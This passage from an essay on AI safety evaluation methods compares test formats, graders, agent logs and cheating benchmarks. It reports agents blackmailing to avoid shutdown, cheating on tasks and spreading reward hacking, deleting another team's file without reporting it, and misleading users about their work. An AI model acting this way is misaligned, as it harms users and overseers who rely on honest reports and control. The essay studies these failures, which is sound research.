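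Röttger and colleagues then asked two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, to write something about each proposition, such as a blog post, and to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions when choosing an option but mostly disagreed with them when writing, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition. This suggests that the format affected how readily the models agreed with a statement, regardless of its politics, although the switches tended to make both models look more right-wing on economics and more libertarian.

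Scoring probably explains little of the reversal. GPT-4 sorted the written answers into "agree", "disagree" and "neither", nearly the same categories as in the other format, and matched human labels on at least 99 of 100 sampled answers from each model. Small changes to the prompt also reversed the stance of the written answers on 13 propositions for GPT-3.5 and ten for Mistral. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting any claim about a model's opinions to the setting tested.

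*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the fixed-choice test as a consistent and manageable way to compare models at scale. It also cites work by Rozado, who found that models leaned in the same political direction on different questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues' results partly support this, because both models stayed on the libertarian left however the multiple-choice prompt was worded. But questionnaires are very similar methods, so by Campbell and Fiske's standard, their agreement is evidence of reliability and is little evidence of the opinions a model would express in an essay.

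### Recognising a safe answer

*SafetyBench* (2023) tests the safety of models with 11,435 multiple-choice questions. Each has one correct answer, so a program can score them cheaply and accurately. The paper reports that models' scores correlated with how safe their generated text was.

In *Fake Alignment*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023) found that many models looked much safer when writing answers than when choosing them. They wrote questions on topics such as fairness, privacy and the law, and gave each one to 14 models twice, first as an open question and then with safe and unsafe answers to choose from. GPT-4 judged at least 85% of every model's written replies safe. On the multiple-choice version, scores ranged from 96% for GPT-3.5-Turbo down to 11% for MOSS, a Chinese open model. The models' average scores on 100 science questions differed by only about five points between formats,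 so trouble with multiple-choice questions doesn't easily explain the safety gap.

Wang, Teng and colleagues concluded that some models had memorised the style of a safe reply without understanding what made it safe. They called this fake alignment, though they did not mean deliberate deception. To test the idea, they trained two of the weakest models to answer the open questions with the exact wording of the correct options. Both models then scored 100% on the open questions. On multiple choice, one model's score rose from 17% to 29% and the other's fell from 11% to 7%. Much as in the two-facet model of honesty, training raised one score and had little effect on the other.

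The very low multiple-choice scores may partly reflect the scoring method. Wang, Teng and colleagues changed the order of the options and passed a model on a question only if it chose safely every time. A model that always picked the first option would score zero. With two options and two orders, random guessing would pass a quarter of the questions, so MOSS's 11% may reflect a preference for a position more than a preference for harmful answers. The researchers describe this rule only for the safety questions, so the science questions may have been easier to pass. They also used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write safe options, which may have helped that model get the top score.

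As with school tests, scores in two formats can be highly correlated and still differ widely. The correlation between the two formats across the 14 models, calculated from Wang, Teng and colleagues' published results, is about 0.46. The models' average score is 95% for writing and 51% for choosing. SafetyBench's finding could therefore be correct but of little help to a developer who needs to know how often a model gives an unsafe reply.

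The two formats also test different things. An open question tests whether the model's own reply is harmless, and a vague reply or a refusal will usually pass. The multiple-choice version tests whether the model can recognise a harmless reply. Wang, Teng and colleagues argue that this matters for AI agents, which have to make decisions as well as write text.

### The same questions in two formats

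Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared the formats on newer models, using 220 questions in matched multiple-choice and open-ended versions. Five models answered each version in two ways. In one, the model received the question directly. In the other, three separate calls to the model each answered the whole question and a fourth call combined their answers. That made 4,400 records. Combining answers had little effect overall, so the results below pool both ways:

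| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Resisting the user's view | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| AI factual recall | Facts about AI systems | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

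On the three alignment tests, models looked better when they wrote their answers. On the general knowledge test, they did better with options.

The main limit of this comparison is that the scoring method changed along with the format. A program extracted the chosen letter from the multiple-choice answers, while a model grader judged the open-ended ones. The 19.6-point gap could therefore come from the models' behaviour, the grader's standards or both, so it isn't evidence that removing the options made any model less sycophantic.

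The MMLU result makes it less likely that the grader was lenient about everything, since that should have raised the open-ended scores there too. But the grader had separate instructions for each benchmark, so it could still have been lenient about sycophancy and strict about facts. Some of the MMLU gap came from questions that made little sense without their options. Removing three of these reduced the gap from 8.8 to 6.0 points when models received the questions directly. Gringras suggests having people mark the answers again without knowing how the original grader scored them.

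Even the BBQ gap may have little to do with bias. Some BBQ passages contain the answer, while others leave it open, so the right response is that nobody can tell. The 28 questions with an answer in the passage account for about four-fifths of the gap. Models got 91.1% of these right with options and 99.3% without them. Much of the extra difference between models in the multiple-choice version may therefore be construct-irrelevant variance, such as trouble with options or with extracting the chosen letter.

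The sycophancy gap varied greatly between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% on multiple choice and 60.0% on open-ended questions, a gap of 2.9 points. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 42.1% to 75.0%, a gap of 32.9 points. GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 15 points on multiple choice but trailed it by 15 on open-ended questions.

With only 70 questions, the evidence for that change of leader is only suggestive. If we count each question once and treat the models' results as independent, the standard error of each 15-point difference is about 8 points. The 30-point difference between the two models' format gaps is better supported, at about 2.6 standard errors. The right correction for a multiple-choice sycophancy score therefore depends on the model, and an evaluator can't just add 20 points to every score.

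An independent replication would also be useful. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, and the sycophancy questions came from an earlier Claude model. Gringras reports both facts and has released the code. The format study was also exploratory. Gringras fixed its design before collecting the data, but added it only after results from a larger, pre-registered study suggested that format mattered.

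### Changing only the scoring rule

That larger study covered six models and 60,112 scored responses. In its refusal test, which mixed dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, the scoring changed while the responses stayed the same. An early version of the study used a keyword rule to detect refusals, and Gringras later replaced it with the model grader named in the pre-registered plan. Across 11,622 responses, agreement between the two methods was only 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

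Gringras compared the methods on five exploratory findings and concluded that the keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. The paper's "boundary softening" finding for DeepSeek V3.2 was a 14.2-point fall under the keyword rule but a 3.6-point rise under the grader. The estimated rate of information leakage between parts of a system was 39.3% under the keyword rule and 4.4% under the grader. A rule that only matched phrases could also misclassify an agent's long reasoning as partial compliance. Only the finding about excessive refusals was much the same under both methods.

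A model grader can also be wrong, but here a second grader agreed with the first on about 95% of the responses checked. The comparison is good evidence that thin scoring can change a conclusion.

Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single safety score averaged over four benchmarks, which is roughly how consistently the score would separate the models if someone repeated the test with similar benchmarks. The estimate was 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 (useless) to 0.879 (very good). Gringras reasonably concludes that nobody should base a release decision on the average, but the result doesn't prove that the average is unreliable. Low reliability would fit the view that "alignment" is several separate qualities, but six models and four benchmarks are too few to show whether reliability is low.

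### Seven ways to test for stereotypes

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested seven models for stereotypes about the same identity groups with seven different tasks. A program scored four structured tasks by matching text, and a model graded three open ones. The score is the share of answered prompts in which the model made the stereotypical choice, so 0.5 means no overall preference. Here are the results for three of the models:

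| Task | Scored by | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Grok-4.1 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose who gets a role or resource | Program | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Choose the more plausible sentence | Program | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Fill in a blank with a group | Program | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Choose how a story continues | Program | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Complete a sentence | Model | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
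| Assign two people to two jobs | Model | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.96 |
| Write a short comparison | Model | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

All three models appear to avoid stereotypes in the story task but almost never do in the fill-in task, so an evaluator who used only one task would reach a conclusion that the other contradicts.

Kumar and colleagues propose that safety training teaches models to avoid stereotypes when a question is obviously about bias, but leaves the stereotypes in place when it isn't. Their figures support this only partly. Choosing who gets a role or resource is one of their two most obvious bias tests, yet every model that answered gave the stereotypical answer at least 91% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini's stereotype score averaged 0.85 on the two most obvious tasks and 0.47 on the four least obvious, the opposite of what they propose. The stereotype score excludes refusals, which fit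 the explanation better. Models refused 16.1% of the role and resource questions but only 9.7% of the sentence completions.

The results don't divide consistently by scoring method either. When the published figures are averaged by scoring method, five of the seven models show more stereotyping on the open tasks, while GPT-5.4-mini and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano show more on the structured ones.

These tasks aren't matched versions of the same question, so response format may not be the only cause of the differences. Some prompts also encourage stereotyped answers. The job task instructs the model to follow "common societal perceptions", and a model that accurately reports what society assumes gets the same mark as one that shares the assumption. The study still shows that a single task is a poor basis for a general claim about bias.

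Models refused the fill-in task 8.7% of the time when it used insulting descriptions of castes, such as "polluted", but 1.0% of the time when it used flattering ones, such as "pure". Kumar and colleagues point out that linking purity to Brahmins, a high-ranking caste, reinforces the same hierarchy as linking pollution to Chamars, a low-ranking one. A narrow test that looked only for insults would miss the flattering stereotypes.

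### When a narrow test is too harsh

In both the Fake Alignment study and Gringras's sycophancy comparison, models looked worse on the test that was easiest to score. People usually worry about the opposite, that narrow tests make models look better than they are. If the open-ended results are closer to ordinary use, a developer relying on multiple choice would have underestimated Opus 4.6 and could have spent months fixing how it handles answer options instead of how it talks to users.

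The open-ended results may not be more accurate, though. A model grader can score a polite evasion as independence, and a reply can be harmless only because it contains nothing useful. Deciding which score is more accurate requires evidence from outside both tests.

### From answers to actions

Writing an answer is still different from acting. An AI agent is a language model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model information, carries out its commands and returns the results. Gringras's main study tested whether scaffolds alone change a model's safety scores. One scaffold let the model reason in steps with simple tools, and another added a second call to criticise the first answer. Each changed the average score by less than one point.

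A third scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate model call and combines the results. It lowered the average from 75.9% to 68.6%. One likely reason is that splitting the question usually removed the answer options, so each call worked on something closer to an open-ended question. When Gringras restored the options for 200 questions, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of their losses, but Llama 4 recovered none. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

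Software can therefore change the format of a question without the evaluator noticing, and the effect depends on the model. But most of these tests still ended with the model choosing a letter, and none gave it a chance to do real damage.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that answers to described situations are a poor guide to what agents do. They criticise the common kind of test that gives a model a short description of a scenario and asks what it would do or which action is right. Judging an agent's safety from these answers requires assuming both that the answers carry over to the model when it works inside a scaffold and that the behaviour carries over from the tested situations to others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the first assumption, which they think researchers have neglected.

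In the main example, an AI company plans to replace a model. In the questionnaire version, the model reads in a short text that the company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself to avoid this, and is then asked whether it will do so. In the agent version, the news is in a cheerful staff email among lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and project files, and nobody mentions copying.

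The two versions differ in four ways:

- **Inputs.** The questionnaire puts the morally important facts in a few sentences. The agent has to find them among a lot of irrelevant material and work out that they matter.
- **Outputs.** The questionnaire offers a proposal to accept or reject. The agent has to build any plan from ordinary commands, each of which may look harmless.
- **Interaction.** The questionnaire ends after one answer. The agent sees the result of each action and can change course, so harm may develop over many steps.
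- **Internal processing.** A scaffold can prompt the model to plan, store memories and pursue a goal over a long period. A model answering a single question usually does much less of this.

This is a detailed case of alteration, in which the questionnaire does the noticing for the model and also supplies the idea of misbehaving.

### How strong is the evidence about agents?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments for each difference, but many of them concern ability. Schick and colleagues, for example, found that a model with tools scored 27.3% on a test about dates, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without them. Yao and colleagues used a scaffold that organised a model's reasoning to raise its success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. These results show that scaffolds change what a model can do, but not that they make it less honest or less willing to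 accept correction.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents, even without any trick to get round their safeguards. In an experiment close to the comparison one would want, MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard safety training, based on human ratings of replies, to a misaligned model. The model then behaved well in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

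Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite Lynch and colleagues, who found that agents from all the leading developers resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down, in up to 96% of cases. This finding alone doesn't show a gap between what models say they would do and what they do. For that, we would also need to know how the same models answered when someone described the situation and asked what they would do.

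A defender of questionnaires can reply that four differences between two situations don't guarantee a difference in behaviour. For instance, two of Gringras's three scaffolds hardly changed average scores. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their evidence is preliminary, that the size of the gap is an open empirical question, and that a well-designed questionnaire may be valid for narrow risks in ordinary chat. They conclude that anyone who uses a questionnaire to certify an agent should first show that the answers predict what the agent does. Kane's approach to validity also requires this, because a claim about an agent's safety is far more ambitious than a claim about its answers.

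### What models say they will do

Newer studies have begun to compare what models say with what they do. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measured how strongly agents committed to following their rules, then pressured them to break those rules. In the baseline condition, every agent expressed strong commitment in every run, but GLM then broke the rules in 6.2% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and Gemma in 2.9%.

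In one sense, the agents mostly did what they said they would. But their statements were useless as a test, because all of them passed, including those from runs that ended in a violation. The paper notes that more specific questions, such as asking the agent to recall the relevant policy, might work better.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked whether models know when they are likely to misbehave. They tested 12 models on nine behavioural evaluations, counting versions with and without extended reasoning as separate models. In the sycophancy evaluation, they measured how often a model abandoned correct answers in each academic subject and asked it to predict those rates. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject.

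Across all the evaluations, models' predictions of their own behaviour from a description of the situation correlated with their actual behaviour at only 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But asking the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, so the models showed no sign of special knowledge about themselves. The average behaviour of other models was a much better predictor, at 0.53. Models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

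These correlations measure only whether a model can tell which situations are riskier for it, whereas many questionnaires are meant to show whether one model looks safer than another. In the agent evaluations, the models also saw only the start of a long task, so a poor prediction may mean that the task was hard to foresee.

Replacing questions with a few realistic scenarios isn't an easy solution either. Blandfort and Pawar had models act in newly written scenarios based on descriptions of the original ones. The correlation between models' behaviour in the new and original scenarios was only 0.14 on average. The exception was an evaluation of misaligned agents, at 0.56. A model's behaviour in one situation can therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour in another. This casts doubt on Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's second assumption, that behaviour carries over from the tested situations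 to others.

Blandfort and Pawar list several studies in which models' stated values did predict their behaviour in particular settings. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that questions about a specific behaviour predicted it much better than broad personality questionnaires did, provided the questions and the task were in the same session. That condition seriously limits the use of such questions in safety testing, because a developer wants to predict what a model will do in later sessions with other people. The paper warns that using self-reports in place of behavioural tests could produce misleading safety certificates.

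The choice of grader can also make self-reports look more accurate than they are. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with 2,500 samples of their writing, rated by 151 people and three model graders. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated with the model graders' ratings at 0.53 but with the human ratings at only 0.18. The human and model ratings agreed fairly well, at 0.59, so an ordinary check of the graders might have missed the problem. An evaluator who checked the questionnaire only against model graders could have mistaken something that models share for evidence that the questionnaire works.

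Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young propose a more direct check, using models deliberately trained to have a known bad tendency. If a test fails to detect such models across a range of scaffolds and situations, it doesn't measure that tendency in any useful way. Researchers could give the same models a questionnaire and a realistic task, and see which one identifies them. The results would still be inconclusive for a model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them.

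## What do automatic checks miss in work that an agent has finished?

An evaluator who doubts what a model says it would do can give it a real task and inspect the result. Programming tasks work well for this because software can check the code automatically. They are also useful for studying thin scoring, because an agent leaves a detailed record of its work and an outcome check usually covers only the last part of that record.

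### Hidden tests

Suppose a user reports a bug in an open-source project, and a developer fixes it and adds tests to check that the fix works. A benchmark designer can turn this into a task by giving an agent the bug report and the project as it stood before the fix. When the agent stops, a program runs the developer's tests on its code. The agent's score depends only on whether its code passes them all. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 tasks, works this way. The agent never sees the tests, so it can't hard-code answers to their inputs.

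One such task was to write a function that extracts part of a string of text without splitting an emoji in half. Its 26 hidden tests covered ten kinds of input. One test checked that taking the first three characters of "hello" returned "hel". None of the tests could check whether another programmer would understand the code, or whether the agent had explained how to use it.

### When people read the same code

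That task comes from a pilot study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents. METR's *Research Update* reported in August 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the hidden tests 38% of the time. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. METR staff then read 15 of the model's submissions and judged that the projects could use none of them as they stood.

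Only four of those 15 had passed the hidden tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core function that the hidden tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing submission usable. The sample is very small, though, and METR's staff did the judging instead of the projects' developers. Both projects also have stricter standards than most software.

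METR ran a much larger comparison in March 2026. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 contributions by five AI models to three projects in SWE-bench Verified. METR did not tell them who or what had written each one. They could accept a change or ask for corrections, as in their normal work, and they gave a main reason for each rejection.

Maintainers can reject good work, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which adjusts a rate of 34% to 50%.

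After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

METR's margin of error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline. With only 47 human changes, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's averages imply that the gap would still be about 16 points if the baseline were 55%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human changes and approved them with less scrutiny, which would make the baseline too high and exaggerate the gap.

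Some of the rejected changes did not fix the reported problem, and others fixed it but broke something else. Many were rejected only for poor code quality, such as wordy code or a style that ignored the project's conventions. The tests should have caught the unfixed bugs, but they were not designed to measure style. The reasons for failure also varied between models. Claude 4 Opus had only slightly more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about quality.

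The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Automatic scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the gap shrank. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for the models of late 2026.

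METR also warns against reading the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Human developers usually revise their work after review, but these agents had one attempt and no feedback. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style.

Both studies measure usefulness, and an agent that writes untidy code isn't necessarily dishonest or disobedient. The studies still matter for alignment because they isolate the effect of the grader. A program and a maintainer judged the same code, so a change in the agent's behaviour can't explain why they disagreed. Gringras's comparison of two ways to score the same refusals has the same advantage.

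### Breaking the rules and still passing

A correct result can hide behavior that matters for alignment, such as cheating, ignoring an instruction, damaging something outside the task or giving a misleading account of the work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators need to examine the log, the record of what the agent received, did and produced.

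A study by Levy and colleagues tested web agents that had to follow a policy document while managing software projects and online shopping. The agents violated the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully. At that rate, an agent that completes half of its assigned tasks completes only about 30% of all its assigned tasks within the rules.

Kirgis and colleagues also examined the logs of 13 models on a test of airline customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings and makes changes, all under a written company policy. The usual score is the share of tasks the agent gets right on all of several attempts, here five.

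In nine of the 50 tasks, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy prohibited. An agent could lose marks on these tasks for following the policy. Another 16 tasks had ambiguous instructions or errors in the database or grading. Leaving out all 25 raised the models' average score from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some increase was inevitable because the search for faults began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, but the researchers confirmed the faults by hand.

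The corrected score still did not show a difference between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when customers pressed for an exception to the policy, a rough ratio because the comparison used only 13 tasks. An airline would want to know which kind of failure to expect, but the score counts a misread date and an improper refund equally.

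### The right answer from the wrong source

An agent can also get a correct result without using the ability the test's designers had in mind. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) say that a benchmark has protocol validity if an agent needs that ability to succeed. They check the record of a run for a shortcut that the test made available, evidence that the agent used it, and credit for the result.

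In one case, the task was to design an efficient procedure for sorting items by comparing them in pairs. The agent submitted the best possible design, which was already public, and got full marks. The log showed no sign that the agent had searched for a design itself. The grading program correctly scored the design as optimal, but that score doesn't show that the agent could have discovered it.

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 records from 15 benchmarks, using a model grader whose findings they checked against the stored files. On Frontier Science, a set of research problems, 67.0% of successful runs had earned credit through a shortcut. In most of these runs, the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. Several other benchmarks had no such cases. The rates are weak evidence of how common the problem is overall, because the researchers had selected suspicious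 runs in advance for five of the benchmarks.

In five cases, the score could be compared with what the agent would have earned without the shortcut. The shortcut inflated the score by between 0.45 and 1.00, where 1 is full marks. The largest increase came from an empty submission that received full credit, which requires no dishonesty.

Evaluators therefore need to count protocol validity and alignment separately. Copying a published answer may be proper if the instructions allow web searches, even though the test then fails to measure reasoning. Conversely, Shao and colleagues do not count a run as misleading if the agent opens a hidden answer file but does not use it, because the score is still accurate. An evaluator studying whether agents respect limits would want to count that run.

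### Measuring cheating itself

When the UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its capability evaluations, it found some in every one, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. But these evaluations were built to measure ability, and the opportunities to cheat differ between them.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat. It gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

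Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. An automatic check that measured only free disk space would have passed the agent's work.

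The differences between models are large, but an overall rate of 0.8% could mean that a model cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Gray Swan also keeps the test items private, which prevents developers from training on them but makes it harder for outsiders to judge where the line between cheating and clever work falls.

How often agents cheat also depends heavily on circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Testing agents alone could therefore greatly underestimate how often the same agents would cheat in a team.

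Some agents also misreport what they have done. Of the cases in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from their logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be less likely to appear on such a list.

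### Tasks that resist scoring

METR has also begun to test agents on work for which nobody can write a good outcome check. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added more open-ended tasks to METR's tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

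Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, so these results may soon be out of date. For now, the results suggest that success on checkable work overstates how well a model will do when success is a matter of judgement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, but these were mostly about programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use the results for training. It similarly warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

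These are still findings about ability, though. A model could be poor at designing evaluations and scrupulously honest about how poor its designs are.

### How far better checks can go

Designers can fix many of these omissions without giving up automatic scoring. A program can check formatting or compare every file before and after a job. In the storage example, comparing the files would have revealed the deletion even though the agent filed no report. This check would have done better than a human who read only the agent's account.

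Scores can also keep more of what automatic checks already measure. Most agent benchmarks reduce each run to a pass or a fail. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Hu (2026) rescored tasks that produce a quantity, such as how much faster a program runs. When Hu reran one benchmark, models that tied on passes differed more than tenfold on the quantity that pass/fail scoring leaves out. Partial credit recovers that difference without a human or a model grader.

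To guard against copied answers, Shao and colleagues recommend removing clues to a task's source and keeping grading files where the agent cannot reach them. They also recommend resetting the system between runs and repeating the audit whenever the tasks or the agents change.

Even cheating can be scored automatically. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted shortcuts in a set of computing tasks so that a program could detect when an agent took one. This avoids relying on human inspection or a model grader, either of which can be wrong.

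A planted shortcut shows only whether the agent took that shortcut, and the agent may have found another. This is Kirgis and colleagues' main reply to people who think better benchmarks would make logs unnecessary. As tasks get longer, even careful designers can't foresee every way around them. In METR's pilot, for example, several agents found the human developer's solution on the web. METR discovered this by reviewing the work, then excluded those runs.

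Side effects are also only partly checkable. A program can list every file that changed, but someone has to decide which changes were harmful. A test designer can specify that a certain file belongs to another team, but in an ordinary office, whether anyone still needs the file may depend on a conversation the program can't access. Programs can also only partly check whether an agent followed a vague instruction, such as a request to avoid disturbing anyone else's work.

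Misleading reports are even harder to catch automatically. A program can detect a false claim that "all tests pass" by comparing it with the log. But an agent that skipped half the job could write a summary that contains only true sentences and still leads the reader to think the job is done. To catch that, a grader has to know what the user cares about and notice what the summary leaves out.

Some differences in how agents behave don't show up in the result. Kirgis and colleagues compare an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators before answering honestly with one that never considers it. Both give the same answer, so no outcome check can distinguish them. Whether the first agent deserves a lower mark is debatable, since it did the right thing in the end. Evaluators can only consider that question after a person or a model grader has read the log, and having experts read long logs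 is expensive.

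## Do automatically scored results predict behaviour that was not scored that way?

Paying experts to read an agent's long logs makes sense only if cheaper scores can't predict what the experts would find. If models that do well on a safety benchmark also behave well in long conversations and real work, evaluators can learn about much of alignment without scoring it. Two studies from 2026 provide the best evidence for relying on narrow tests in this way.

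### Ten questions instead of hundreds

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks totalling 5,255 questions. Item response theory estimates a hidden trait, θ, from answers to individual questions, using the standard curve σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is how strongly a model tends to give the answers that the benchmark rewards.

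Once researchers have fitted the curves, they can calculate how much information each question provides about a particular model:

a²P(1 − P)

P is the model's probability of passing. If a = 2, a question that the model has an even chance of passing provides 1 unit of information, and one that it passes 95% of the time provides 0.19, so an evaluator would need about five of the easier questions to get the same information. An adaptive test picks the most informative question, updates its estimate of θ after the reply, and repeats.

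The researchers tested this on models they had left out of the fitting. On three of the benchmarks, estimates of the full scores from about ten adaptively chosen questions had 18–34% less error than estimates from ten random questions. Rankings based on the ten adaptive questions correlated with the full rankings at 0.92 to 0.94, at 1–3% of the cost. The advantage held only for short tests. With 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

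In Kane's terms, this is strong evidence for generalisation but not for extrapolation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that a short test can reproduce a benchmark's results even if the benchmark doesn't predict safety in deployment. A parallel study, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), argues that even validating safety benchmarks against each other makes little sense, because they target different kinds of harm.

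### Three factors, or three ways of scoring

To find out what the eight benchmarks have in common, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three 77%. They chose three, though they acknowledge that the data don't clearly favour three over two.

| Benchmark | Intended to test | Scored by | Factor |
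|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | Giving truthful answers | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |
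| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Text matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling health requests that may be harmful | Text matching | Contextual harm |

Two of these benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlate at 0.89, so someone who has run one learns little from the other. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, at about −0.7, because models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. Refusal strictness is almost useless for predicting truthfulness, with a correlation of 0.01.

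The groups also closely match the scoring methods. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test refusal, but they belong to the contextual harm factor instead of the refusal factor. They are the only benchmarks scored by matching text, while a language model grades every benchmark in the refusal factor. Campbell and Fiske would suspect that the scoring method accounts for some of this pattern. For example, the contextual harm factor may partly reflect how often a model words its refusals in ways that the matching rule detects. Someone could check this by having a language model rescore the existing AdvBench replies and seeing whether AdvBench then joins the refusal factor. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that the factor names are summaries and not necessarily validated constructs.

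Even if all three factors are real, they explain 77% of the variance in scores on these eight benchmarks, which don't cover every aspect of safety. None of them tests whether a model admits its own mistakes, for example, so the correlations between them can't show whether that behaviour is related to the three factors.

Suppose an evaluator adds a benchmark for admitting mistakes, and the three factors explain none of its variance. If each benchmark has a variance of 1, the factors explain 0.77 × 8 = 6.16 out of a total of 9, or 68%. If the evaluator added eight unrelated benchmarks instead of one, the share would be 39%, though the original eight would not have changed. Likewise, in the two-facet model of honesty, any number of tests of G would produce a clear factor for G and no sign of H.

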